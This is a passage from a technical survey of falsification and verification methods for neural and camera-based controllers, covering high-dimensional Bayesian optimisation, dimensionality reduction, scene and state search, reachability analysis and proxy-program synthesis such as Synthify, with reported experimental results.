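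Researchers still dispute why the simple method works. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that when the initial length scale is short, the gradient used to fit the model vanishes and the length scale stays at its starting value. Longer initial values avoid this. They also found evidence that success with around 1,000 variables comes from searching near the best points so far rather than from an accurate model of the whole function. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables using little more than linear regression, after mapping the inputs onto a sphere to stop the search from going to the edges of the box. They consider global optimisation all but impossible when there are only about as many evaluations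 as variables, because that is too few even to fit a linear approximation around one point.

In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) re-ran six leading methods on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables. Switching off the deliberate sampling near the best points made no difference to ordinary Bayesian optimization on the tasks they show, which complicates the view that it succeeds through local search. They doubt there is enough evidence that any more complex model beats a simple Gaussian process. Several papers that reported such gains had compared their models against weak or faulty versions of the simple one. The ranking of methods was fairly stable across the six tasks but changed from one artificial test function to the next. Researchers are also still adjusting the ordinary method. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026)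 argues for using one length scale for all variables when data are scarce.

For camera-based systems, these results weaken the case for random embeddings without making pixel search useful. The largest benchmark tunes the coefficients of a linear controller for a simulated walking figure. This closely resembles filling in a program sketch with 6,392 blanks, about twice as many as a sketch for a 32 by 32 colour frame would have. But very few combinations of pixel values form a plausible photograph, while any choice of coefficients gives a valid controller. The benchmarks also reward finding a better point than before, which is enough for a tester who wants one counterexample, but a local search that finds none is weak evidence of safety.

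### Preserving distances

A projection can also compress images that already exist. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, concerns any n points in a space of any dimension and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1. It states that a linear map F to k dimensions exists such that every pair of points u and v satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Fu − Fv‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

provided that k is at least 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3). To prove it, one chooses F at random, with normal entries scaled so that squared lengths are correct on average. For this k, the chance that a given pair violates the inequality is at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them does is at most 1 − 1/n. This is less than one, so at least one choice of F works for all of them.

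The required number of dimensions, k, does not depend on the original dimension. For 10,000 images and a tolerance of 20%, k is 2,126. This reduces a colour frame with 1.8 million values by a factor of almost 850, but a frame with 3,072 values by less than a third. The lemma gives no reduction for the 128-pixel taxiing image, which already has fewer than 2,126 values. Letham and colleagues also mention the advantage that a random projection needs no training data.

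The lemma covers a fixed set of points. Any linear map from D to k dimensions sends a (D − k)-dimensional family of patterns to zero, and adding one of these patterns to an image leaves its code unchanged. Recorded images are unlikely to differ by exactly such a pattern when the map F is random, but an optimiser with access to F can construct one.

A more basic limitation for control is that the distances in the lemma are differences in pixel brightness, which need not reflect which action is correct. Photographs of the same empty road at noon and at dusk are far apart, although the correct steering is the same. The projection also keeps two photographs close together if they differ only in a distant pedestrian, even though the correct action may differ.

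### t-SNE as a front end for a controller

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 to draw high-dimensional data as a map, usually in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues propose using it to extend their synthesis tool to images. Given n images x₁, …, xₙ, t-SNE works as follows.

1. For each image i, it turns distances into probabilities of picking image j as a neighbour: p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all images other than i.
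2. It sets each width σᵢ so that every image has the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, and 30 is a common value.
3. It averages the two directions to get one weight per pair, pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n.
4. It places n points y₁, …, yₙ on a plane, often at random, and gives each pair the weight qᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), divided by the sum over all pairs.
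5. It moves the points by gradient descent to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of weights. The penalty is heavy when neighbours end up far apart and light when distant images end up close.

t-SNE outputs only a list of n positions, one for each recorded frame. Suppose a synthesis tool uses 1,000 recorded frames to fit the rule φ = a·y₁ + b·y₂ + c, where φ is the steering angle and y₁ and y₂ are a frame's map coordinates. The next frame from the camera has no coordinates, so the rule cannot produce a steering angle for it. Running t-SNE again on all 1,001 frames may rotate or rearrange the map, and the fitted values of a, b and c would then no longer apply. Falsification needs the reverse mapping, from coordinates to images. A search over the plane would propose a point between the recorded frames, but t-SNE cannot turn that point into an image.

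Distances on the map are also unreliable. If all the distances between images become ten times larger, step 2 makes every σᵢ ten times larger, so the probabilities stay the same. Because each image gets its own width, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear about the same size on the map. A rule that steers in proportion to a map coordinate needs distances on the map to correspond to metres on the runway, and the method does not ensure this.

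t-SNE can draw well-separated clusters even when all the images are almost equally far apart. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in step 1 by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels in the division, so the map does not change. Giving each image its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that image and zero for all others, produces exactly these distances. If two pairs of images are at distances 1 and 10 and C is 10,000, the new distances are 100.005 and 100.5, yet t-SNE draws the same clusters as before. Independent noise in every pixel has roughly this effect, since it adds a similar amount to all squared distances. The map is therefore fairly robust to camera noise, but it cannot show how distinct two groups of images were.

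Later variants remove some of these obstacles. Parametric t-SNE trains a neural network to produce the coordinates, so it can place a new frame immediately without moving the old ones. The new positions are reliable only for frames similar to the training images. A decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the image from its coordinates, provides an approximate inverse. Parametric UMAP, a related method, can be trained with one. Adding a penalty for differences between distances before and after the mapping can preserve distances better, but it preserves neighbourhoods somewhat less well. None of these changes includes the correct action in the training objective. That requires a different objective, such as predicting the action from the coordinates.

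### Two images with one code

Aliasing, in which different observations receive the same code, limits any controller that acts only on the code. Suppose an encoder e maps two images o₁ and o₂ to the same code z, but the images require different actions a₁ and a₂. The controller outputs the same action u(z) for both, so it is wrong on at least one of them. If the actions are numbers, the larger of its two errors is at least |a₁ − a₂|/2. For example, if one image requires full braking (1) and the other requires none (0), the controller is off by at least 0.5 on one of them, regardless of how it was synthesized.

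Nearly equal codes cause a milder version of the problem. If two images require different actions a₁ and a₂ but their codes are only a distance δ apart, the controller's slope must be at least |a₁ − a₂|/δ, so small errors in the code produce large errors in the action. A controller that also stores earlier codes can sometimes tell the two images apart if the frames before them had different codes.

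A good code for steering should merge images that show the same view under different clouds. For the taxiing rule, the code needs to keep only the single number 0.74p + 0.44θ, since that determines the steering angle. This number is the same for an aircraft 5 metres off the centreline with no heading error and for one on the centreline with a heading error of 8.4 degrees. The rule steers both identically, but the first is 5 metres from the runway's edge and the second is 10. A code can therefore be enough to choose the action but not to compute the robustness value.

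### A pedestrian in a large frame

Many encoders learn by compressing images and rebuilding them with as little squared error as possible. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 high covers about 0.03% of a frame of 1000 by 600 pixels.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the pedestrian's 200 pixels differ from the road behind by 0.5. Rebuilding the frame without the pedestrian adds 200 × 0.5² = 50 to the total squared error. An unnoticeable error of 0.01 in each of the frame's 600,000 pixels adds 600,000 × 0.01² = 60. An encoder trained to minimize this total therefore does better by erasing the pedestrian than by getting every pixel slightly wrong. If the frames with and without the pedestrian then share a code, no controller acting on the code can brake correctly for both, by the aliasing argument.

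Distance-preserving projections also give the pedestrian little weight. Adding the pedestrian moves a frame by √50 ≈ 7, while a uniform brightness change of 0.05 moves it by about 39. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection and t-SNE both start from these distances, so a slight change in the light counts for more than the pedestrian. A learned code may still keep small objects, since its training objective can give them extra weight. Experiments discussed later test whether trained encoders keep them in practice.

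### How many dimensions images have

If real images vary in few directions, a short code could in principle describe them all. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of directions for several standard image collections from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On an m-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of images inside by about 2^m, so these distances give an estimate of m.

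For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the estimates range from 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours the calculation uses. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each at the usual size, they range from 26 to 43. These are averages over unrelated pictures, and the estimate for video from one road could be lower or higher. They are also calculated from pixel distances, so a pedestrian who appears rarely and looks tiny in the image would hardly affect them.

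Spaces with dimensions in this range are still large to search. Cutting each of 26 variables into two intervals gives about 67 million cells, and 43 variables give nearly 9 trillion. The code may also need more coordinates than the intrinsic dimension. A circle is one-dimensional, but every continuous map from a circle to a line sends at least two of its points to the same position. A smooth m-dimensional surface may need up to 2m coordinates to avoid such collisions, which would be 86 for the highest ImageNet estimate.

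## Falsification experiments that search scenes or states instead of pixels

A tester with a simulator can keep the search space small without compressing images by searching over the parameters the simulator uses to render them. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, for example, the search covers six numbers, including the aircraft's starting position and heading. Other testers search over the vehicle's possible states, or still alter pixels but choose only one number per frame.

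### Stand-ins for the camera

Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that range the car relies on a camera and an image classifier, which switches the braking system to a warning mode when it detects a vehicle. Three things define a run: the initial speed (up to 40 miles per hour), the initial distance (up to 60 metres), and the picture, which is one of 256^(1000×600×3) possibilities. The run fails if the distance reaches zero.

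Their method, compositional falsification, leaves the pictures out for as long as possible:

1. Replace the classifier with a stand-in that is always right, and use the falsification tool Breach to map which combinations of speed and distance are safe.
2. Make the same map with a stand-in that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the first stand-in and unsafe with the second. This is the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on the classifier.
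4. Test the real classifier on its own, looking for pictures it gets wrong at the distances in that region.
5. Run the full system, with the real classifier, on the speeds, distances and pictures that look dangerous.

Step 3 assumes that a classifier that is sometimes wrong does no more harm than one that is always wrong. That is plausible for a brake, since each correct detection can only make the car slow down sooner. But a steering system might pass with both stand-ins and still fail when the classifier alternates between right and wrong answers.

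For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road from three scene parameters: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each scaled from 0 to 1. They tried 1,000 combinations, spaced more evenly than random draws. A grid with ten values per parameter would have the same number of points. They interpolated between the results to predict where the classifier would miss the car. On 300 new pictures, the prediction disagreed with the real classifier 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3, two networks trained on the ImageNet photographs. This step takes little computation because it involves no driving simulation.

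AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. The table shows results for the full system with dark pictures (brightness 0.2). The car ahead is in the left lane at sideways position 0 and in the right lane at position 1. The robustness value is the smallest distance during the run, in metres.

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Sideways position | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
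| 25 | 40 | 0.5 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 | 12.41 |

Three other suspicious combinations were safe in the full system, with robustness values between 7.40 and 9.93, so step 5 does remove spurious counterexamples. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes. The sampling found one isolated error, but the car was 4.88 metres away, where the brake uses radar instead of the classifier.

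In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues used no stand-ins and trained a small network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The network reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. They then varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel. The network missed the cow in a cluster of these scenes, and most of the simulations they ran with missed cows ended in a collision. They did not run a competing search method in either experiment, so the results show that a search over three or four numbers can find camera-related failures, but not how much effort it saves.

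A stand-in for the camera can also supply true values with errors added. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues studied a simulated light aircraft that estimates its position from camera images of the runway. They first gave the controller the true values and let Breach add noise to one quantity at a time. They raised the noise limit until Breach could cause a landing to violate a requirement within five attempts. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres in sideways position and 2 degrees in roll. The camera system's errors averaged 0.28 metres and 0.07 degrees, and landings that used the camera and started on the correct glide path met every requirement.

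Shoouri and colleagues then tested a 21 by 21 grid of starting points, up to 10 metres off the glide path sideways and vertically. With true positions, the aircraft tolerated sideways deviations from −6 to 7 metres and vertical ones from −9 to 8. With the camera, these ranges shrank to −4 to 6 and −7 to 6, and their edges became less sharp. Some landings failed because the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the picture. Adding noise to one quantity at a time cannot reproduce this, because the error depends on how the aircraft is moving and affects several estimates at once. The noise tests also made only five attempts per noise level, so the tolerances are probably too generous.

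### One number per frame in pixel space

Julian and colleagues tested the taxiing controller by altering pixels directly. For each frame, their search chooses one signed number instead of 128 pixel values. The number's size, δ, is the most any pixel may change, and its sign is the direction in which to push the rudder. Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks, then finds the pixel changes within that limit that push the rudder command furthest in that direction.

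Marabou can only perform yes-or-no checks, such as whether any pattern within the allowance can shift the command by at least ε. It either returns such a pattern or proves that none exists. To estimate the largest possible shift, Julian and colleagues run ten of these checks in parallel, with evenly spaced values of ε. Each round narrows the range containing the largest shift to an eleventh of its width, so a few rounds are enough.

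Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial runs and spends more time on the promising branches, chose the sequence of allowances. It looked for the most likely failure, counting small pixel changes as more likely than large ones. In the simplest version, the search used the full allowance in every frame and chose only between left and right. This version found no failure with an allowance of 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With 0.028, it steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 frames, and with 0.04 in 11.

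The search can be large even with only one number to choose per frame. Two options per frame give about two million sequences over 21 frames, while six options give about 6 × 10^35 over 46 frames. With an allowance of 0.035, the search with two options found a failure after 21 frames with a log-likelihood of −148. The search with six options found a far less likely failure, after 46 frames with a log-likelihood of −250. The six options included the original two, so the larger search could have found the more likely failure but missed it.

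As a baseline, Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random patterns per frame, which takes about the same time. They report that their method found failures with more likely disturbances than the baselines did, as one would expect, because random pixel changes cancel each other out. However, the method needs the network's weights and a network small enough for Marabou to analyse quickly (this one has 32 nonlinear units). It also considers only the pattern with the largest immediate effect on the rudder, although a different pattern might do more harm several frames later.

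### Working backwards from unsafe states

If the surroundings and lighting stay fixed, each state of the vehicle produces one image, and the controller responds to that image with one action. The camera and controller together are then a function of the state, regardless of how many pixels the image has. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses this to compute the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the vehicle becomes unsafe within a given time. The images that lead to failure are the ones the camera records in those states.

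For the taxiing aircraft, they used three state variables: the sideways position p, the position along the runway and the heading. In simplified form, the computation runs as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the states with 101 values per variable, which makes 1,030,301 states.
2. At each grid point, let the simulator draw the image, which has 216,000 values, and record the controller's steering command.
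3. Give each state x its current safety margin l(x), here 10 − |p| metres.
4. Work backwards from the end of the time period, setting V(x) = min(l(x), V(x′)), where x′ is the state that follows x a moment later.

Once the computation reaches the start of the period, V(x) is the smallest margin over the whole run that begins at x, which is the run's robustness value. The tube is the set of states where V is zero or less. The result is approximate because V must be interpolated between grid points, and the computation can miss a failure region smaller than a grid cell.

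The method saves time by rendering each image only once, even though many runs pass through the same state. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every grid state, at 6 seconds each, would have taken 67.5 days.

A tester looking for a single failure would not simulate a run from every grid state, though. One of the less obvious failures found came up about once in every 145 random simulations, or roughly once every 15 minutes of computing. Spending 6.5 hours to compute the tube makes sense for a tester who wants to know all the places where failures begin, or to compare them under different conditions.

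In that failure, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch in the images, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely from the same starting point at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the centreline and caused failures that did not occur in the morning. Chakraborty and Bansal had to compute a new tube for the night because the method treats the time of day as fixed.

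They also tested a wheeled robot that navigates an office using 224 by 224 pixel colour images. The robot has five state variables, and the grid had about 24 million states. The computation took 6.5 days, including 6 days to render images and run the network. They extrapolated from ten runs that separate simulations would have taken about 11,000 days. The robot clipped table corners, tried to pass through gaps that were too narrow, and headed for a glass door. It also drove into one particular wall, but when they recoloured that wall in the image, the network output a sensible path again.

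Each variable added to a grid multiplies the time needed, so a sixth state variable with 21 values would increase the robot's 6.5 days to about four and a half months. Chakraborty and Bansal acknowledge this problem and suggest replacing the grid with sampling-based methods.

### Regions where the image stays the same

A digital camera divides its view into pixels, so moving it slightly may not change the image. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* to cover every position. They define an image-invariant region as a set of positions from which the camera records exactly the same image. The controller gives the same command throughout such a region, so they can move the whole region as a block.

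The procedure starts with a small box of possible initial positions. It picks one position, draws the image seen from there, and uses the scene's geometry to calculate a region around that position in which every corner of every object stays in the same pixel. It repeats this until these regions cover the box. The network then runs once per image, and each region moves according to the command for its image. If a region hits an obstacle on the way, the procedure has found a collision. Otherwise it divides the region again at its new location and continues until every region has reached the target.

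The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Habeeb and colleagues therefore wrote another version that merges regions with the same command and moves them together. Merging adds some positions the vehicle could never reach, so this version traces each collision back to the start to check that it is real.

They applied both versions to a simulated drone that follows a road using 49 by 49 pixel colour images, or 7,203 values per frame. The drone's state is its position in three dimensions. It usually started somewhere in a box of one cubic centimetre and flew 9.5 metres. Eleven of the 18 test cases were safe. The basic version proved this for two within its 30-minute limit. The merging version, which had no time limit, proved it for all eleven in 3 to 40 minutes each, although one needed a smaller starting box.

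Habeeb and colleagues also built a falsifier that first follows the regions whose commands point towards obstacles. They compared it with ordinary simulations from random starting points, ranked in the same way, and gave each method 30 minutes per scene. In seven of nine scenes, the simulations found no collisions, while the falsifier found between 1 and 12, taking between 27 seconds and 12 minutes to find the first. Collisions were common in the other two scenes, where the simulations found 23 and 15 and the falsifier found 8 and 3. The simulations found their first collision in one second, while the falsifier took several minutes in one scene and about a minute and a half in the other. Tracking whole regions is therefore useful when failures are too rare for a few random runs to find one.

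The method needs a complete geometric model of a scene where only the drone moves, and the largest scene had just 786 edges. The camera always points in the same direction, although Habeeb and colleagues describe how to extend the method to a turning vehicle. The requirement of identical images would also be hard to meet with a real camera, because slight noise would make two pictures from the same spot differ.

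### Changing a scene step by step

If a tester moves an obstacle near the end of a track, the run stays the same until the car senses the change. Khen Elimelech and three colleagues built a falsification method on this observation in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026). They call it meta-planning, because it treats the search for a failure as planning a route to any scene in which the run fails. Each point on the route consists of a scene, the simulated run in that scene and the sensor readings from the run. Each step changes the scene, for instance by moving obstacles, and repeats the simulation only from the moment the sensor readings would differ.

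The search for a route uses an adapted version of the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a standard robotics algorithm. It grows a tree of scenes from an initial one. In 80% of steps, it changes the scene in which the car came closest to a collision. In the remaining steps, it draws a random scene and changes the most similar scene in the tree, so that the search does not get stuck in one area.

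The test system was a simulated car on a winding track with three round obstacles. Its neural controller received a 100 by 50 pixel lidar image, which shows distances to surrounding objects, instead of a camera picture. The search had six variables, which set the positions of the obstacles. The researchers ran each method 20 times on each of three track lengths, and each run continued until the method found a collision. The table gives the average effort on the shortest and longest tracks. A control step is one cycle of sensing and acting, so the number of steps measures the total length of simulation.

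| Method | Short track: scenes | Short track: control steps | Long track: scenes | Long track: control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, random choices | 117 | 3,731 | 195 | 14,547 |
| Meta-planning, always nearest to failure | 78 | 2,509 | 143 | 10,372 |
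| Meta-planning, RRT comparing scenes | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |
| Meta-planning, RRT comparing scenes and runs | 72 | 2,397 | 120 | 8,250 |

On the long track, the best version of meta-planning needed about a third as much simulation as random sampling, mostly because it tested fewer scenes. Reusing the early part of each run also cut the average simulation per scene from about 91 control steps to 68. This second reduction depends on the sensor. The lidar covers only a short stretch of track, so most changes to the scene don't affect its readings at first. A camera with a long view would pick up many of them sooner, and a change in the sun's angle would alter the image from the first frame.

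The advantage over Bayesian optimisation is less certain. On the short track, Bayesian optimisation tested 59 scenes on average and the best meta-planner 57. Bayesian optimisation ran with the default settings of a standard software package, and comparisons against untuned versions of this method have misled researchers before. The experiment had only six variables, so it does not test the newer Bayesian methods for hundreds or thousands of variables. The failures were fairly easy to find, since random sampling needed only 240 scenes on the hardest track. The researchers do not claim that meta-planning will always perform best, and say that different methods suit different problems.

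### Failures outside the chosen variables

Each of these searches holds something fixed, so it cannot find failures that occur only when that thing changes. In the AlexNet results, for example, a car starting at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres away braked in time for a vehicle in the right lane but hit one in the middle of the road. A tester who assumed that vehicles stay in their lanes, and so left sideways position out of the search, would have recorded that starting speed and distance as safe.

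Adding parameters makes such gaps less likely, but covering six parameters as finely as Dreossi and colleagues covered three would take a million pictures instead of 1,000.

Dreossi and colleagues defined the mapping between their parameters and the images by hand. They left for future work generating suitable parameters automatically from the training images and measuring which parameters most affect the classifier's output. An automatic method would still learn only from variations that appear in those images.

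Chakraborty and Bansal doubt that there is an obvious way to describe complex colour images with a few informative numbers, so they search over the vehicle's states and let the simulator supply the appearance of everything else. Their results partly support this approach, because the search exposed failures involving runway markings, wall colours and glass doors, which were not search variables but were present in the simulated surroundings. The researchers then had to inspect the images to work out the causes. The search would also have missed any failure caused by something the simulator never draws, such as a skid mark.

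*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* proposes a more flexible scene description, in which the number of objects can vary during the search. The tester still decides what kinds of object may appear, and the experiment always used three obstacles of the same size.

Another precaution is to have testers choose the parameters without knowing what the training data covered. For the tests in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Boeing gave a team at Berkeley its network without describing the training images, so the testers could not tailor the search to conditions that the training had neglected. This makes the test fairer, but it does not help with conditions that the testers failed to think of.

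Pixel search needs no list of conditions, but it allows only small changes, at most 0.04 in the failures that Julian and colleagues reported, so it can't produce large ones such as dark skid marks. A scene search can make such changes, but only if someone has included them among its parameters. Some researchers try to avoid choosing between the two by training a network on recorded images and searching over the short codes it learns.

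## Synthesis experiments: programs that stand in for controllers

A search over scenes or states still has to run the neural controller at every step of every simulation. Shi and colleagues' tool, Synthify, avoids most of that computation by searching with a linear proxy program. They have tested it only on controllers with 2 to 18 numerical inputs. Other research on turning neural controllers into readable programs also starts from a few named quantities, even when a camera image is available.

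### Fitting the program

Synthify chooses the coefficients of its linear sketch with an evolution strategy, a search by random variation:

1. Start with random coefficients θ.
2. Draw 25 random changes to the coefficients and add the 25 opposite changes, which gives 50 altered copies of the program.
3. Run each copy alongside the neural controller and score it by how closely the two outputs match. Rescale the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
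4. Update the coefficients with θ ← θ + (α/mσ) · Σ NᵢRᵢ, where Nᵢ is the change made to copy i, Rᵢ is its score, m is the number of copies, σ = 0.1 is a noise setting and α = 0.05 is the learning rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 10,000 times, stopping early if the difference between the program and the network falls below 0.1.

Suppose a program has one coefficient, currently −0.50, and the network steers as if the right value were −0.74. If two copies of the program have coefficients of −0.60 and −0.40, the first matches the network better, so the rescaled scores are +1 and −1. The update then adds 0.05/(2 × 0.1) × (−0.1 − 0.1) = −0.05, which moves the coefficient to −0.55.

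### Searching with the program

Synthify runs simulated annealing on the system with the program in place of the network. It first splits the safety requirement into parts. The self-driving car, for example, must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and stay within 2 metres of the centreline. Each of these has a left and a right limit, which makes four parts. Because a search on the combined requirement tends to find the easiest violation repeatedly, Synthify targets one part at a time. It chooses the part at random with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the one with the lowest robustness value so far.

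When a counterexample is spurious on the neural controller, Synthify refines the program. It runs the evolution strategy again from the current coefficients, starting the simulated system from the spurious counterexample and using a learning rate 50 times smaller. It does this only once per spurious counterexample to avoid fitting the program too closely to a single run.

### Results on eight systems

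Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool that runs simulated annealing on the original controller. They used eight of the 15 simulated systems that Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) published with *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Each tool made 50 attempts per system, and the results are averages over ten repetitions. Synthify found a violation in every attempt, so the table gives success rates only for PSY-TaLiRo. Its last two columns describe Synthify's programs. The output error is the average difference between the program's output and the network's, with both rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

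| System | State variables | Outputs | Coefficients | PSY-TaLiRo success rate | Output error | Spurious counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | 5 | 99.8% | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 0.14 | 4.4 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 1 | 3 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 6.3 |
| Self-driving car | 2 | 1 | 3 | 96.2% | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0% | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | 4 | 32 | 42.0% | 0.11 | 0 |
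| Eight-car platoon | 15 | 8 | 128 | 0% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 2 | 38 | 99.0% | 0.40 | 0 |

Synthify's success rate was 100%, a relative improvement of 83.5% over PSY-TaLiRo's average of 54.5%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the four-car platoon and the three systems where PSY-TaLiRo found nothing.

Synthify was also 12.8 times faster at finding one violation, averaging 2.6 seconds to PSY-TaLiRo's 33.2. These averages exclude the three systems where PSY-TaLiRo failed, and most of the gap comes from the four-car platoon, where Synthify took 1.0 second and PSY-TaLiRo took 129.2. On the other four systems the averages are about 3 and 9 seconds, so the typical speed-up is closer to threefold.

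All eight controllers were known to be unsafe. Shi and colleagues left out the other seven systems in the set because their controllers had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments. The results therefore don't show how well a proxy program finds rare failures.

Shi and colleagues also switched off parts of Synthify to see what each contributed. Without refinement, the success rate fell to 87.5%. Without a proxy program, it fell to 51.7%, and the time for 50 attempts rose from 97 to 781 seconds. Each version made the same number of attempts however long they took, so the difference in speed doesn't explain the lower success rate. One possible explanation is that the robustness value changes more smoothly when a linear program is in control, which would make the search easier.

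Targeting one part of the requirement at a time made the failures more varied. Synthify found violations of 83.9% of the parts on average, compared with 46.0% when it searched on the combined requirement and 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo. Shi and colleagues chose the probability of 0.9 after trying eleven values on the same eight systems, so the 83.9% may be slightly too high.

Simulating the plant took 66.3% of Synthify's running time. The neural controller took 5.2%, the linear program 4.3%, fitting the program 9.4%, refining it 1.4% and the search algorithm the remaining 13.4%. Speeding up the controller further would therefore save little time on these systems.

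Synthify again succeeded in every attempt on three systems with larger controller networks, which had layers of 1,200, 900 and 800 units, while PSY-TaLiRo's success rate averaged 39.2%. The size of the linear program does not depend on the size of the network.

### How closely the program has to match

The average output error was 0.19, which Shi and colleagues consider strong agreement. For comparison, two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average, so the oscillator program, with an error of 0.40, hardly imitates its network. Yet it produced no spurious counterexamples, while the self-driving program, which had the smallest error (0.07), produced 3.5 in 50 attempts. The average across all eight systems was 2.1 spurious counterexamples.

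Output error is therefore a poor guide to whether a proxy's failures are real. It averages over 1,000 control steps, most of which may not affect safety, while a failure may depend on a few steps near the limit. The number of spurious counterexamples is a more direct measure, but it excludes failures the proxy misses.

### Images and videos

Shi and colleagues call their eight systems end-to-end because a single network turns the inputs into control signals. They mention Tesla's and Nvidia's driving software as commercial examples of the same design, but none of their eight systems has a camera. They state as a limitation that images and videos add many variables to the linear sketch, which can greatly enlarge the search during synthesis and make it hard to find a program that captures the controller's behaviour.

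They suggest two ways around this. One is to reduce the images to fewer dimensions with t-SNE before fitting the program, but t-SNE assigns no coordinates to new frames. The other is to replace the linear sketch with a compact neural network, produced by model compression, as the proxy. They tested neither and left both for future work.

The number of coefficients is only part of the difficulty with image inputs. The program for the eight-car platoon has 128 coefficients, almost as many as the 129 that a linear program would need to steer from the 8 by 16 pixel taxiing image, and Synthify fitted the platoon program well enough to find real failures in every attempt. But each platoon variable keeps its meaning throughout a run, so a fixed weight can make sense for it, while what a pixel shows changes from frame to frame.

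A proxy that reads the true state from the simulator might save more time than Synthify saved on its eight systems, because the simulator would need to render images only to fit the proxy and check its failures. If the number of spurious counterexamples stayed at 2.1, 50 successful attempts would need about 52 checks. That number would probably rise, however, because refinement changes only the coefficients and cannot make the proxy respond to a shadow or anything else that appears only in the image.

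Shi and colleagues also suggest using code-generating large language models to write the proxy programs. A language model could produce a form better suited to images than a weighted sum, such as a program that finds the centreline and then steers towards it. The centreline detector would still have to work in any light and on any runway surface, and is much harder to write than the steering rule.

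### Racing with named sensors

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good behaviour. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used it to train a neural network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, then searched for a short program that imitates the network. TORCS provides up to 89 sensor readings and an optional camera view, but their programs used 29 of the sensors and no images.

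The acceleration program they found uses only two of the 29 readings, the engine speed R and the car's position across the track. It sets a target T for the engine speed, which is 0.44 if the position is within 0.001 of the track's centre and 0.40 otherwise. It then computes

acceleration = 3.97 · (T − R) + 0.01 · S + 48.79 · (R_previous − R)

where S is the sum of the last five differences between target and engine speed. This is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard design that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change.

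To find such programs, the search lists templates that a sketch allows, with up to five nested if-statements, and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the numbers in each. It also runs the current program for a lap, records what the network would have done at each point, and adds these answers to the data, because an imperfect program soon gets into situations that the network never encountered on its own laps. The search was already fragile with 29 meaningful inputs. When Verma and colleagues removed either the sketch or the extra data, it reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could complete a lap.

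The full method produced programs that were slower than the network but steered more smoothly. Lap times were 61.6 seconds for the program and 54.3 for the network on an easier track, and 158.9 and 109.7 seconds on a harder one. On four tracks not used in training, the programs finished every race, while the networks crashed in every one.

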